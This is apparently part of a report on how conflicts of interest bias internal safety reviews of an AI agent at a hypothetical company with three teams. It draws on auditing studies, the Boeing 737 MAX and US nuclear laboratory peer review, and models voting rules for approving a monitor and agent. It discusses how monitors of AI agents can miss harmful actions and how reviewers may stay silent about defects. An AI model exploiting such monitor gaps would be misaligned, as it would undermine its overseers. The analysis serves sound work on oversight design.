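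A board that accepted a 9% chance of disaster would be reckless, but this reviewer would profit from accepting it, even though a disaster would wipe out her shares. Her loss is limited to what she owns, while other people bear the rest of the harm. She may care about those people far more than about the money, but her shares still give her a financial incentive to accept the risk.

Equity can also affect what people say after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned equity and would drop the provision. Even if a company never uses this kind of power, it could make a reviewer hesitate to disagree publicly.

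The US Securities and Exchange Commission's independence rules bar accountants who work on a company's audit from owning any of its shares. OpenAI adopted a weaker rule for its directors when it created a profit-making arm in 2019. Only a minority of them could hold financial stakes in the new arm, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission of the non-profit parent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors of AI companies be required to disclose financial ties, and that there be a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a developer.

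An AI company could apply similar rules to employees on its review board. A reviewer might exchange her shares for cash or a diversified fund when she is appointed. A weaker option would bar reviewers with large holdings from voting on a launch. Requiring reviewers to keep their shares for several years after an approval would not make them cautious enough. They would lose money if the agent later caused harm, but the calculation above already assumes that a reviewer loses everything in a disaster.

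Buying out a senior engineer's shares would be expensive, and many engineers would refuse to give up the chance of large gains, so a company might struggle to find reviewers who understand its models. Reviewers who sold their shares would still be influenced by salary and promotion, and those who expected to return to a job with equity would still have a stake in the company's growth.

### Auditors whom the polluters paid

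The sceptic also claims that control over a person's income biases their judgement. The best field evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain industrial plants to have an annual environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system.

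The trial covered 473 plants, and the researchers assigned about half of them at random to the new system. It changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was higher than plants usually paid.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
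- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The researchers also had technicians measure pollution at these plants to find out how accurate the ordinary reports were.

The auditors' reports were very inaccurate. They showed 7% of plants exceeding the limit for particulate matter, or fine airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change relative to how much the readings vary, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Auditors had no power to clean up a factory, but the plants changed their behaviour when auditors reported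 more honestly.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully at plants in the new system than at plants that still chose and paid them. This suggests that the terms of the work mattered more than the individual auditor's honesty.

The trial is weaker evidence about employees, because its auditors were outsiders throughout. It does show that outside reviewers can be very unreliable when the party under review chooses and pays them, so hiring an outside firm would not by itself solve the three-team company's problem.

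An employee could be more or less dependent than an outside auditor. An auditor in Gujarat could lose one client and keep the others, whereas an employee who upsets her company may lose her whole income. But a plant could easily choose a new auditor every year, while replacing an employee takes longer, and colleagues may notice if a manager removes every reviewer who objects. The trial does not show which effect is larger.

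It also cannot show how much each change contributed, because most plants in the new system got several of them together. Central payment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements. That matters for AI because repeat measurements can check only part of a safety review. Someone could rerun the tests on Team B's monitor, just as technicians could return to a chimney and measure it again, but no instrument can check a reviewer's judgement that those tests were sufficient.

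### Bias in honest auditors

The auditors in Gujarat probably knew that many of their readings were false. The sceptic makes the more troubling claim that control over pay also affects people who are trying to be honest. Most of the direct evidence for this comes from experiments.

*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which students estimated the value of a fictional company that was for sale. Everyone received the same information, but some played auditors for the buyer and others played auditors for the seller. The researchers then asked the auditors for a private estimate of the company's true value and rewarded them for accuracy. The sellers' auditors still gave estimates about 30% higher on average than the buyers' auditors did. The auditors no longer had any reason to please their clients, so they had probably come to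 believe their own figures.

In a further experiment, 139 professional auditors from a large accounting firm judged five ambiguous cases. Half of the auditors imagined that the company in question had hired them, and the others imagined that they worked for a different company doing business with it. Those who imagined working for the company were on average 30% more likely to accept its accounts as complying with accounting rules. This is a relative increase, so if the others had accepted 50 cases out of 100, these auditors would have accepted about 65.

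Work on legal disputes suggests how such a bias arises. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of people the file from a real road accident case and asked them to negotiate a settlement. 28% of pairs failed to agree when participants knew their side before reading the file, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Their interests seem to have affected how they read the evidence. Members of a company's review board likewise always know their side before they read the safety case.

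These experiments are limited because the professional auditors only imagined a client. They had no legal liability, no reputation at stake and no colleagues checking their work, all of which might restrain a real auditor. In *An Experimental Investigation of Self-Serving Biases in an Auditing Trust Game*, King (2002) found that the bias disappeared when auditors belonged to a group that put social pressure on them to follow its norms. Such pressure could help in a safety department whose members admire a well-argued refusal, but it could make matters worse in one where everyone is proud of never having delayed a launch.

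Evidence from real audits is less alarming. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied US companies in financial difficulty. They found no significant link between how much auditors earned from a client for other services and how likely they were to warn that it might fail. They suggested that auditors' fear of lawsuits and of losing their reputation outweighed the extra fees. However, every auditor in the study depended on the client for at least the audit fee, so the study could only compare degrees of financial dependence.

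Reviewers at the three-team company would have fewer of these restraints. Nobody is likely to sue an individual employee over an internal approval, and an AI safety reviewer has no professional licence to lose. If outsiders never learn who approved the agent, the reviewer's reputation is safe too. The experiments make it likely that a financial tie can bias an honest person, but 30% is a poor guide to how much it would bias someone reviewing an AI agent.

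### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The aircraft maker Boeing is a large real-world example of employees approving their own company's product. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has long allowed private engineers to check designs on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these engineers itself, and they reported to the agency even though manufacturers paid them. In 2009, Boeing moved to a system called Organization Designation Authorization, in which the company chose and managed the engineers. These engineers, known as authorised representatives, decided for the FAA whether parts of a design met its rules.

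Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after receiving false data from a sensor. Several inquiries followed, and some examined the authorised representatives.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised representatives who replied had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Several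 authorised representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

The *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), by an international team of aviation regulators, also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who did this work for the FAA, and suggested conflicting priorities as a possible cause.

Boeing later changed how it managed the representatives. In February 2024 an expert panel that Congress had ordered the FAA to set up found that the new structure gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere with the representatives or retaliate against them, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings used in staff cuts. This supports the sceptic's claim that the employer keeps some control even after reform.

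The survey is limited evidence because it recorded how the representatives felt, and a person can feel pressure without giving in to it. It also did not compare them with FAA engineers. The House committee found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected, so having a different employer did not protect those experts' judgement from the company's influence.

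Defenders of delegation argue that the people who design an aircraft understand it best. In 2019 Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary endorsed delegation the following year. Outsiders could find an AI agent even harder to understand than an aircraft, because its builders may learn of a new behaviour months before anyone else.

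Expertise is a good reason to involve employees in a review but a weaker reason to let them make the decision, because the 737 MAX case also shows that experts may not pass on what they know. Some of Boeing's approved experts knew that a pilot had responded too slowly, and the regulator did not learn of it from them. If the three-team company relies on its own engineers' knowledge, it needs to make sure that knowledge reaches the people who decide.

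The comparison with Boeing probably makes the three-team company look better than it should. Boeing's representatives acted for a public regulator that could withdraw the company's authority, and they checked designs against detailed legal rules. An AI company's board normally acts for the company and has far fewer agreed rules to apply.

### How much an employee's approval is worth

The sceptic is right that no internal rule removes all of an employer's control, but a rule can still be useful. Auditors in Gujarat became far more truthful when plants lost the power to choose and pay them, and Boeing's reforms reduced the opportunities for retaliation. Companies can, for example, restrict who may appoint, pay or dismiss a reviewer, an approach known as insulation.

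A sceptic could reply that these changes had outside support. Researchers and the state regulator ran the new system in Gujarat, and Boeing reformed its structure after two crashes, while under scrutiny from Congress. An AI company that writes its own rules can change them the week before a launch. This objection is better than the claim that internal rules never work, because it concerns who can change the rules.

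Even if some pressure remains, an employee's decision provides information. Suppose 80% of the systems that reach a board are safe. A reviewer under no pressure approves 95% of the safe systems and 20% of the unsafe ones. Another reviewer, under pressure from the company, approves 99% of the safe systems and 50% of the unsafe ones.

Of 1,000 systems, 200 are unsafe. The reviewer free of pressure approves 760 safe systems and 40 unsafe ones, so 5% of the systems she approves are unsafe. The reviewer under pressure approves 792 safe systems and 100 unsafe ones, so about 11% of the systems she approves are unsafe. Her approval is weaker evidence that a system is safe, but it is still some evidence, because 20% of all the systems are unsafe.

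The reviewer under pressure makes more reliable refusals than her colleague who is free of it. She rejects 8 safe systems and 100 unsafe ones, so about 93% of her refusals are correct, compared with 80% of her colleague's. The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever pressure makes a reviewer reluctant to refuse but leaves her able to recognise danger. If an employee on the three-team board refuses to approve the agent despite the possible consequences for her, the company has good reason to stop. If she approves it, the company should look for evidence that does not depend on her judgement.

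## Rival teams as reviewers of each other

Team A's engineers have built their own monitor, so few people could examine Team B's as well as they could. They know which parts are hard to get right and where a tired engineer might take a shortcut. But they also have something to gain if the board rejects Team B's version, which could make their reviews unreliable despite their expertise.

### What rivals bring to a review

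The most obvious advantage is expertise. Team A's engineers could start right away, while an outsider might need months to learn how the monitor works, and by then Team B would have changed it.

Rival teams would also bring different methods. In the earlier calculation, Team B's monitor missed all 100 harmful actions of a kind absent from its test examples. Suppose Team A used other examples, and its prototype monitor catches half of those actions. Running the prototype on the same tasks would find about 50 harmful actions that Team B's monitor missed. Team A's monitor does not have to be better than Team B's to help, as long as the two miss different actions.

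Rivals are also more likely to review the work thoroughly. An engineer whose own prototype is next in line will read through to the appendix, while a reviewer with no stake in the monitor may read only the summary and ask a couple of questions.

### How a rival's review can go wrong

The same motive can lead to sabotage. Team A could exaggerate a small fault or keep quiet about a repair it knows how to make. It could also steal Team B's techniques for its own prototype, because a proper review requires seeing how the monitor works. If Team B anticipates this, it may withhold whatever Team A does not ask for, and the board then gets an expert review of only part of the monitor.

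The opposite danger is that teams will be lenient about defects in each other's work. All three teams want the agent in use, and Team A knows that Team B may soon review its model.

Favours can bias a reviewer against a third party too. *Conflict of Interest in Third-Party Reviews* reports an experiment in which a reviewer assessed one firm's product but could also benefit economically from that firm's rival. The researchers traced the bias in the reviewers' reports to reciprocity between the reviewer and the rival. The firm under review then invested too little in quality. Team B may likewise have less reason to improve its monitor if it expects an unfair report.

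The board can end up rejecting a safe agent if the reviewing team sabotages the review, or approving a dangerous one if the team is too lenient. How tempted the team is to do either depends on what it stands to gain and lose.

### When silence pays

Suppose Team A is reviewing the monitor and finds a defect that nobody else has noticed. Reporting the defect would delay the agent's launch while Team B fixes it. In invented units, an on-time launch is worth 15 to the company and 10 to Team A, which would get bonuses and credit. If the agent launches with the defect, there is a 5% chance of an accident that costs the company 600. Team A would bear at most 100 of this, because the company can cancel bonuses or break up the team but cannot make its engineers repay the whole loss.

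| | Team A | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from launching on time | 10 | 15 |
| Average loss from the defect | 5% of 100 = 5 | 5% of 600 = 30 |
| Net result of silence | +5 | −15 |

Team A gains by staying silent, even though its silence harms the company. Teams B and C would also stay silent if they faced the same gains and losses, so adding reviewers from those teams would not help. The teams would not need to agree to this, since each would have its own reasons to stay silent.

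The company wants to hear about any defect with more than a 2.5% chance of causing the accident, because above that point the average loss exceeds 15. Team A has a financial reason to report only defects with a chance above 10%. It would rather not mention those between 2.5% and 10%, some of which could ruin the company.

### When a false objection pays

Rivalry can end this silence, because Team A may gain if Team B's monitor is rejected. Let *G* be Team A's gain if the board adopts its prototype instead. Reporting the 5% defect delays the launch but earns Team A *G*, while staying silent is worth 5. Team A will therefore report the defect if *G* is more than 5.

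But a large prize may tempt Team A to invent defects. Let *q* be the chance that the board believes a false objection, and *F* the penalty if the board sees through it. When the board believes the objection, Team A gains *G* and loses the 10 it would have had from an on-time launch. A false objection therefore pays when

*q*(*G* − 10) > (1 − *q*)*F*.

If *G* is 30 and *F* is 10, Team A benefits on average from lying whenever the board has more than a one in three chance of believing the lie. If *G* is less than 10, Team A is worse off lying even if the board is certain to believe it, because the team loses more from the delay than it gains from the new monitor.

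A prize between 5 and 10 would thus reward Team A for reporting the 5% defect without rewarding it for inventing one. To get Team A to report smaller defects too, down to the 2.5% that the company cares about, the prize would have to be at least 7.5.

No company could set the prize so precisely, since nobody knows what a promotion or a share of the compute is worth to a team. Team A may also fear revenge. If it expects to lose an average of 5 because Team B holds up its model in return, the prize must exceed 10 for Team A to gain by reporting the 5% defect.

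The board has more control over *q*. It could require every objection to come with evidence that someone else can check, such as a record of a harmful action that the monitor missed. This would block most false objections while still letting true ones succeed. It works less well for a worry that nobody has yet turned into a test. A heavy penalty for mistaken objections would be unwise, because an engineer who was only 60% sure of a defect might not report it.

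### Sabotage in contests

Companies often reward people for doing better than their colleagues. Lazear and Rosen (1981) showed in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* that if workers are indifferent to risk, paying them by rank can produce the same efficient result as paying them for individual output.

Workers can also improve their rank by making colleagues do worse. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) finds that when rewards depend on comparisons, narrowing the pay gap reduces uncooperative behaviour that harms the firm. It concludes that some narrowing is efficient among workers whom the firm compares with each other.

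Suppose a promotion is worth 60 to an engineer on Team A. Writing an unfair review of a rival raises her chance of getting it by five percentage points, which is worth 3 on average. If the risk of exposure and a bad conscience count as a loss of 2, she gains by writing the review. Cutting the promotion's value to 30 would reduce the 3 to 1.5, and the review would no longer be worth writing. The cut would also halve her reward for honest work that improved her chances, so the company would not want to reduce the promotion's value to zero.

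A company that needs a joint sign-off has another reason to keep some of the gap in rewards. If the rewards were equal, Team A would gain nothing by replacing the monitor and would have no reason to sabotage Team B. But it would again be comparing 10 from an on-time launch with 5 from the defect, so it would still have a reason to be lenient.

### Competitors who judged each other's drawings

Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, tested how competition affects reviewers. They asked 144 people to draw pictures on a computer, submit them to one of several exhibitions and review each other's work. In each round, each person scored three pictures from 0 to 10 without knowing who had drawn them. Pictures with high scores went on display and earned money for their creators.

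In one version of the game, every displayed picture earned a fixed sum. In the other, the artists whose pictures were displayed split the reward, so a reviewer could gain by keeping someone else out. For example, three artists sharing a reward of 12 would get 4 each, but if one of them was rejected, the other two would get 6 each.

Some reviewers deliberately marked down pictures by people competing with them for the same exhibition, according to Balietti's article in The Conversation, *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*. Reviewers also agreed with each other less under competition. Hiding the artists' names did not prevent the deliberate marking down, because reviewers could still tell when they were judging a competitor. The three-team company could not hide who built the monitor, because everybody there already knows.

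The researchers then collected 23,627 ratings of the pictures from 620 people outside the game. Competition had made the pictures more varied and innovative, but not significantly more creative on average. Competing reviewers rejected more pictures, but the average quality of those on display did not improve, because the reviewers also rejected more of the good ones. A board therefore could not assume that harsher reviews from rivals reflected a higher standard.

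The game probably exaggerates how harsh Team A would be. Reviewers lost nothing by rejecting a picture, whereas rejecting the monitor would delay Team A's own model. For the same reason, the game cannot show how lenient rivals become when they all want the same launch. Taste also matters in judging a drawing, so a spiteful score is hard to refute, but Team B could answer an unfair claim about its monitor by rerunning the test.

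Friendlier reviewing may work well when answers can be checked. *Cooperation between Referees and Authors Increases Peer Review Accuracy* describes a game in which players solved problems like those in a graduate admissions test, or accepted or rejected each other's solutions. In one version, players knew who was reviewing them. Cooperation made the reviews more accurate. This suggests that Teams A and B should work together to reproduce a test result, even if the board does not trust them to decide together what the result means.

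### Rules that remove a reviewer's stake

A company could also change the rules so that Team A gains nothing from an unfair report. Under an impartial selection rule, as defined in *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (2024), changing only the scores one person gives to others does not change that person's own probability of being selected.

Such rules can choose the monitor with the worse review. Suppose the company wants one monitor, Teams A and B each tell the board that the other's is good enough, and the rule breaks the tie in favour of Team B. If Team A had instead reported that Team B's monitor was unsafe, Team B would still win, because Team A's report cannot make its own monitor the winner. The rule would then have chosen a monitor that its only reviewer rejected over one that its reviewer approved. *Deterministic Impartial Selection with Weights* (2023) uses this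 argument to show that any impartial rule that picks one winner without using chance can fail completely in the worst case. A safety board could avoid this by rejecting both monitors, but it would then have to delay the agent.

Adding participants does not solve the problem. Fischer (2013) notes in *Optimal Impartial Selection* that an impartial rule that does not use chance must sometimes choose a person with no nominations when others have some, or a person with one nomination when another person has been nominated by everyone else. According to *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), a survey of the field, if there are several prizes and each participant nominates one other, an impartial rule can ensure that every winner has at least one nomination and that anyone nominated by all the others wins. But this requires at least four participants, and the company has three teams.

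The survey also describes a conflict between impartiality and privacy. A board might want to count nominations without knowing who made them, so that nobody could take revenge. But when there is one prize and the rule doesn't use chance, the only impartial rules that allow this give the prize to the same person whatever the nominations are.

The organisers could toss a coin for each participant to decide whether that person is a judge or a candidate, then choose the candidate with the most votes from judges. Nobody can gain by lying, because judges cannot win and candidates' votes do not count. The most popular participant has a one in two chance of being a candidate, and on average half of that person's supporters will be judges, so on average the winner will have at least a quarter as many votes as the most popular participant. More elaborate rules raise this guarantee to a half, which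 is the best possible for a single winner.

Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025), in *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, improve on this by giving the rule a guess about who has the most nominations. When each person nominates one other and there is one winner, their rule picks the most nominated person if the guess is right. If the guess is wrong, the winner still has, on average, at least half as many nominations as the most nominated person. They mention AI alignment as a possible application. A company might base the guess on test scores, but few boards would want to use the rule to choose a safety component because its choice is partly random.

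Discarding the highest and lowest scores is a simpler way to limit sabotage. Suppose five reviewers would honestly give the monitor 9, 8, 8, 8 and 7, an average of 8. If a rival changes one of the 8s to 0, the average falls to 6.4, but discarding the highest and lowest scores limits the fall to about 7.7. This is reasonable when the board is comparing two acceptable designs. However, a 0 might also come from the one reviewer who noticed a fatal defect, so discarding extreme scores is dangerous when the board is deciding whether either design is safe.

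The three-team company has another option, because each component has one team that has not built a version of it.

| Component | Current builder | Team with a rival prototype | Team with no version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent model | Team A | Team C | Team B |
| Monitor | Team B | Team A | Team C |
| Permission software | Team C | Team B | Team A |

Team C could choose between the two monitors, since it has not entered that contest. But Team A would then choose between two versions of the permission software, one of them Team C's. If Team C favours Team A's monitor, Team A can return the favour. Impartial rules that treat each contest separately do not prevent such trades. Researchers usually assume that people will tell the truth once they can no longer affect their own chances, but this assumption leaves out favours, friendship and grudges.

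A more serious limit is that these rules decide who wins a prize, whereas all three teams share the result of a launch decision. If every team gains from a launch, any report that can stop it also affects the team that wrote it. A strictly impartial board would therefore have to ignore everything the teams said about whether to launch. It could still use an impartial rule earlier, to choose which monitor goes into the agent.

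### How the US weapons laboratories review each other

Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear part of US nuclear weapons, and a third laboratory, Sandia, designs the rest. All three belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a US government agency. Since the United States stopped nuclear explosive tests in 1992, Los Alamos and Livermore have had to rely more on simulations and on each other's criticism.

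The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes how Los Alamos and Livermore check each other's results using different computer codes and physical models. Both tend to trust an answer when their results are similar. If the results differ, they try to find out why, and both usually learn something. Each of the three NNSA laboratories takes part in about 800 reviews a year, and roughly half involve someone from outside the laboratory.

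This arrangement developed partly in response to failed tests. Paul Peercy, who co-chaired the study, told Congress that most reviewers originally came from the designers' own laboratory. Reviews between laboratories became more common after Livermore's first three tests failed, according to the hearing transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition* (2016).

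Peercy also described a case closer to the three-team company. Sandia had one branch in Albuquerque and another beside the Livermore laboratory, and each reviewed the other's designs. The branches had the same employer but developed very different cultures, because each came to resemble the design laboratory it worked with. Peercy thought this had made them independent of each other. His account suggests that teams under one employer can keep different habits of thought, although distance and different partners helped Sandia's branches do so.

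In 1996 and 1997, the laboratories carried out a "dual revalidation" of the W76, a warhead carried by US submarines. A team from Los Alamos and a team from Livermore, each working with Sandia staff, separately examined the weapon's design, test history and service record. The National Academies called this competitive, although neither team was promoting its own design. The teams were not completely separate, because both drew their component groups mainly from Sandia's Albuquerque branch. The laboratories did not repeat the exercise and later used smaller reviews that people found less cumbersome.

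In 2001 the government assigned Livermore to refurbish the W80, a warhead that Los Alamos had designed. Livermore's engineers had to study their rival's work thoroughly before they could change it, and Los Alamos then reviewed their changes several times. An AI company could do the same by asking Team A to maintain Team B's monitor for a while. Team A would have to learn how the monitor worked, and would inherit any defect it overlooked.

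A 2003 law required the yearly assessment of each weapon to include red teams, which are groups whose job is to attack an argument or a system. These teams have members from all three laboratories, challenge the design team's assumptions and report to the laboratory's director. Sandia also has an internal assessment team that reports to Sandia's director.

The laboratory directors and the NNSA added the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process in 2008. The director of one laboratory chooses questions about a weapon that laboratory is responsible for. A team at the other laboratory investigates them with its own models and reports directly to that director. The director considers the report and a response from the weapon's design team when writing a yearly letter on the state of the weapons.

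Nobody wins or loses money because of these reviews. The National Academies thought this made technical exchanges more constructive, and some current and former directors considered it an important reason for the programme's success. *G* in the earlier calculation is therefore close to zero, and a team gains almost nothing by raising a false objection. Honest criticism also doesn't delay a profitable launch, so reviewers have much less reason to be lenient. An AI company could separate reviews from budgets more easily than it could remove the pressure to launch.

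The process also gives the requesting director a lot of control. A director who did not want to hear about a problem could leave it off the list of questions. In the three-team company, the head of Team B should not decide alone what Team A examines or who receives the result.

### The contest that left resentment

In the 2000s, Los Alamos and Livermore competed to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead, each with a Sandia team. Both sides produced innovative designs, then criticised each other's at a large meeting attended by managers and staff from the NNSA and the Department of Defense. The criticism led to substantial improvements in both designs.

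The competition also caused lasting resentment between the laboratories and mistrust of the NNSA, which the National Academies still found in 2015. The rivals had no chance to criticise each other's ideas privately, or to respond as scientists and engineers, before formally presenting their designs to the NNSA and possible users, so engineers heard about their mistakes in front of the people who would choose the winner. Congress then cancelled the programme before either laboratory had built a prototype, so nobody learned whether the designs were practical.

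The National Academies recommended that the NNSA write down the requirements and the criteria for choosing a winner before any future contest began. They also recommended that rivals review each other's work, and have time to respond, before anyone presents the results outside the NNSA.

The three-team company could follow a similar order. Team A would first send its criticisms of the monitor to Team B, which would have two weeks to correct misunderstandings and repair defects. The board would then receive the original criticisms, Team B's answers and a list of what had changed. It should see the original criticisms even if both teams say they have settled everything, because teams that want the same launch could use a private exchange to agree not to report problems.

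### When rivals become too alike

Rivals are less useful as reviewers if they work the same way. The National Academies reported a concern that Los Alamos and Livermore were becoming less independent as staff and managers moved between them and the government encouraged them to share codes and analysis methods. The report advised the laboratory directors to watch who sat on review panels. It also recommended that both laboratories keep separate design capabilities, and accepted that this would cost more.

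After the 2016 hearing, Congressman Jim Cooper asked in writing whether reviews might suffer if the same people sat on the boards of both laboratories. The study's co-chairs replied that the laboratories could avoid the problem if each director remained vigilant. This is a weak safeguard because a shared board could influence both directors.

An AI company would find it much harder to keep its teams different. Engineers may move easily between teams, and all the teams may use the same code and test data. If Teams A and B built their monitors from the same model and the same examples, Team A's prototype might catch none of the 100 unfamiliar actions instead of half. The company could require the teams to use different models and keep their test examples separate, though it would pay twice for similar work.

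Even true rivals can overlook the same problems. Sandia's own reviewers missed a mathematical error in a safety feature, and a British reviewer who had never worked on weapons systems found it. The board therefore has reason to add someone from outside the competing teams, even when those teams are competent and honest.

### How far the weapons comparison goes

The National Academies judged peer review at the laboratories to be healthy and found no clear example of a review that had missed a problem. That is encouraging but hard to interpret, because without nuclear tests a defect that every reviewer missed might remain hidden for years. The committee also found few reviews that had forced a major change of course. It suggested that the laboratories' engineers usually get things right and find many of their own mistakes while preparing for a review.

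The Air Force or Navy sometimes chose not to make a change that reviewers had good reason to recommend, perhaps because of cost or other priorities. Rivals can supply the board with evidence, but somebody else needs the power to act on it.

All members of the committee agreed with its report, but Peercy told Congress that some of the experts who reviewed it did not fully support its conclusions. The disagreement he described was about whether the laboratories needed to design new weapons to keep their skills, not about whether rivals made good reviewers. By then Congress had created a Stockpile Responsiveness Program in its defence authorisation act for 2016, and the co-chairs said the program fitted their recommendations on design contests well. The 2015 report describes the laboratories' review practices as they were when it was written, which matters if it is used as a model.

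Los Alamos and Livermore depend on the same government sponsor, but each has its own director, and neither director controls the other's staff. In the three-team company, one chief executive can move Team A's best engineers, cut Team B's compute and tell both teams that the launch date will not change.

The weapons laboratories can also check their simulations against decades of data from real nuclear tests. The National Academies described such a test as "in some sense the ultimate" form of peer review. Teams reviewing a new kind of AI agent have no comparable record of how earlier versions behaved over many years. But they can run the agent itself thousands of times, which the laboratories cannot do with a warhead. If Teams A and B disagree about how often the monitor misses a known kind of attack, the board can order a test and have an answer the same week. Testing will help less when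 the teams disagree about an attack that nobody has seen, or about what the agent might do only once in ten million tasks.

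## How the voting rule shapes the errors of a joint decision

Board members can be divided even when the rival teams give them good evidence. If one reviewer thinks the monitor has a dangerous defect and two others disagree, the outcome depends on how the board combines their opinions.

The board can make two kinds of error: a false approval, which lets an unsafe system pass to its next stage, and a false block, which stops a safe one. Requiring more reviewers to agree to approve a system makes false approvals rarer but false blocks more common.

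### Four ways to decide

Suppose the board has three reviewers. Each notices a real defect 70% of the time and wrongly objects to a safe system 10% of the time. Assume for now that they judge independently, so one reviewer's mistake doesn't change the chance that the others make it too.

A single approver would approve 30% of unsafe systems and block 10% of safe ones.

Under majority approval, an unsafe system passes if at least two reviewers miss the defect. Exactly two miss it with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7, or 18.9%, and all three miss it with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%, for a total of 21.6%. The same calculation for mistaken objections gives a false block rate of 2.8%. A majority makes both errors less often than a single approver because two reviewers who judge correctly outvote one who doesn't.

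Under unanimous approval, an unsafe system passes only if all three reviewers miss the defect, which happens 2.7% of the time. But a single wrong objection blocks a safe system, so the board approves only 72.9% (0.9³) of safe systems and blocks the other 27.1%.

The board could also hear every team and investigate each objection instead of counting votes. Suppose it upholds 95% of correct objections and dismisses 80% of mistaken ones. It then approves the 2.7% of unsafe systems that draw no objection, plus 5% of the rest, or 7.6% of all unsafe systems. It blocks a fifth of the 27.1% of safe systems that draw a mistaken objection, or 5.4% of all safe systems.

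These results depend on how well the board investigates. If a launch deadline leads it to dismiss 40% of correct objections, it will approve about 42% of unsafe systems, which is worse than letting one reviewer decide alone.

The best rule depends on how bad each error is. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 systems that reach the board are unsafe. Compared with majority rule, unanimity prevents about 38 false approvals and causes about 194 extra false blocks, so it is better only if a false approval is more than about five times as bad as a false block. Unanimity is better than the careful hearing only if a false approval is more than about 18 times as bad. Both thresholds rise if fewer of the systems are unsafe.

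### Chains of approval

Companies often pass a decision from one person to the next instead of holding a vote. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways to organize decision-makers who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if each level approves it in turn. In a polyarchy, any decision-maker can approve a project alone, and a project that one person rejects can go to another.

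If each of two people approves a project with probability *p*, a hierarchy approves it with probability *p*² and a polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². A hierarchy of two of the board's reviewers would approve 9% of unsafe systems and block 19% of safe ones, while a polyarchy of the same two would approve 51% of unsafe systems and block 1% of safe ones.

An AI company could create a polyarchy by accident if it lets an executive resubmit a rejected agent, unchanged, to a second approver and then a third. An unsafe agent's chance of approval would then rise from 30% to about 66%. To prevent this, the company could send a rejected agent back to the same board, along with the earlier objection and a list of the teams' changes.

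A chain of three approvers makes the same errors as a unanimous board of three, but it takes less work because the first objection ends the review. An unsafe system would get an average of 1.4 reviews instead of three. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) weighed this work against the two errors to find the best size for each kind of organisation and the best level of consensus for a committee. Their approach suggests that a board should weigh the extra work and the effect on both errors before adding reviewers or requiring more of them to agree.

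A chain has two drawbacks. Safe systems usually have to wait for three reviews in a row, and the last approver sees only systems that two colleagues have already accepted. In the example, about one in 37 of the systems she sees would be unsafe, so she might reasonably stop expecting to find one.

### When reviewers share a mistake

Real reviewers are rarely independent. The three engineers may have trained together, read the same test report or relied on the same log with missing file records.

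If the three teams share one judgement half the time and judge independently otherwise, they unanimously approve an unsafe system 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2.7% of the time, or about 16.4%. That is about six times the 2.7% rate when they always judge independently.

| Rule | False approvals, independent | False blocks, independent | False approvals, judgement shared half the time | False blocks, judgement shared half the time |
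|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single approver | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 21.6% | 2.8% | 25.8% | 6.4% |
| Unanimity of three | 2.7% | 27.1% | 16.4% | 18.6% |
| Board decision after a hearing | 7.6% | 5.4% | 20.5% | 3.7% |

Adding reviewers would hardly help. A board of ten reviewers who share a judgement half the time, and who must approve unanimously, would still approve 15% of unsafe systems and would block about 38% of safe ones. Adding even more reviewers could not bring false approvals below 15%, because in half of all cases the whole board shares one judgement. Replacing one of the three reviewers with someone who uses different data and methods would help more than adding seven similar colleagues.

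### Voting against one's own evidence

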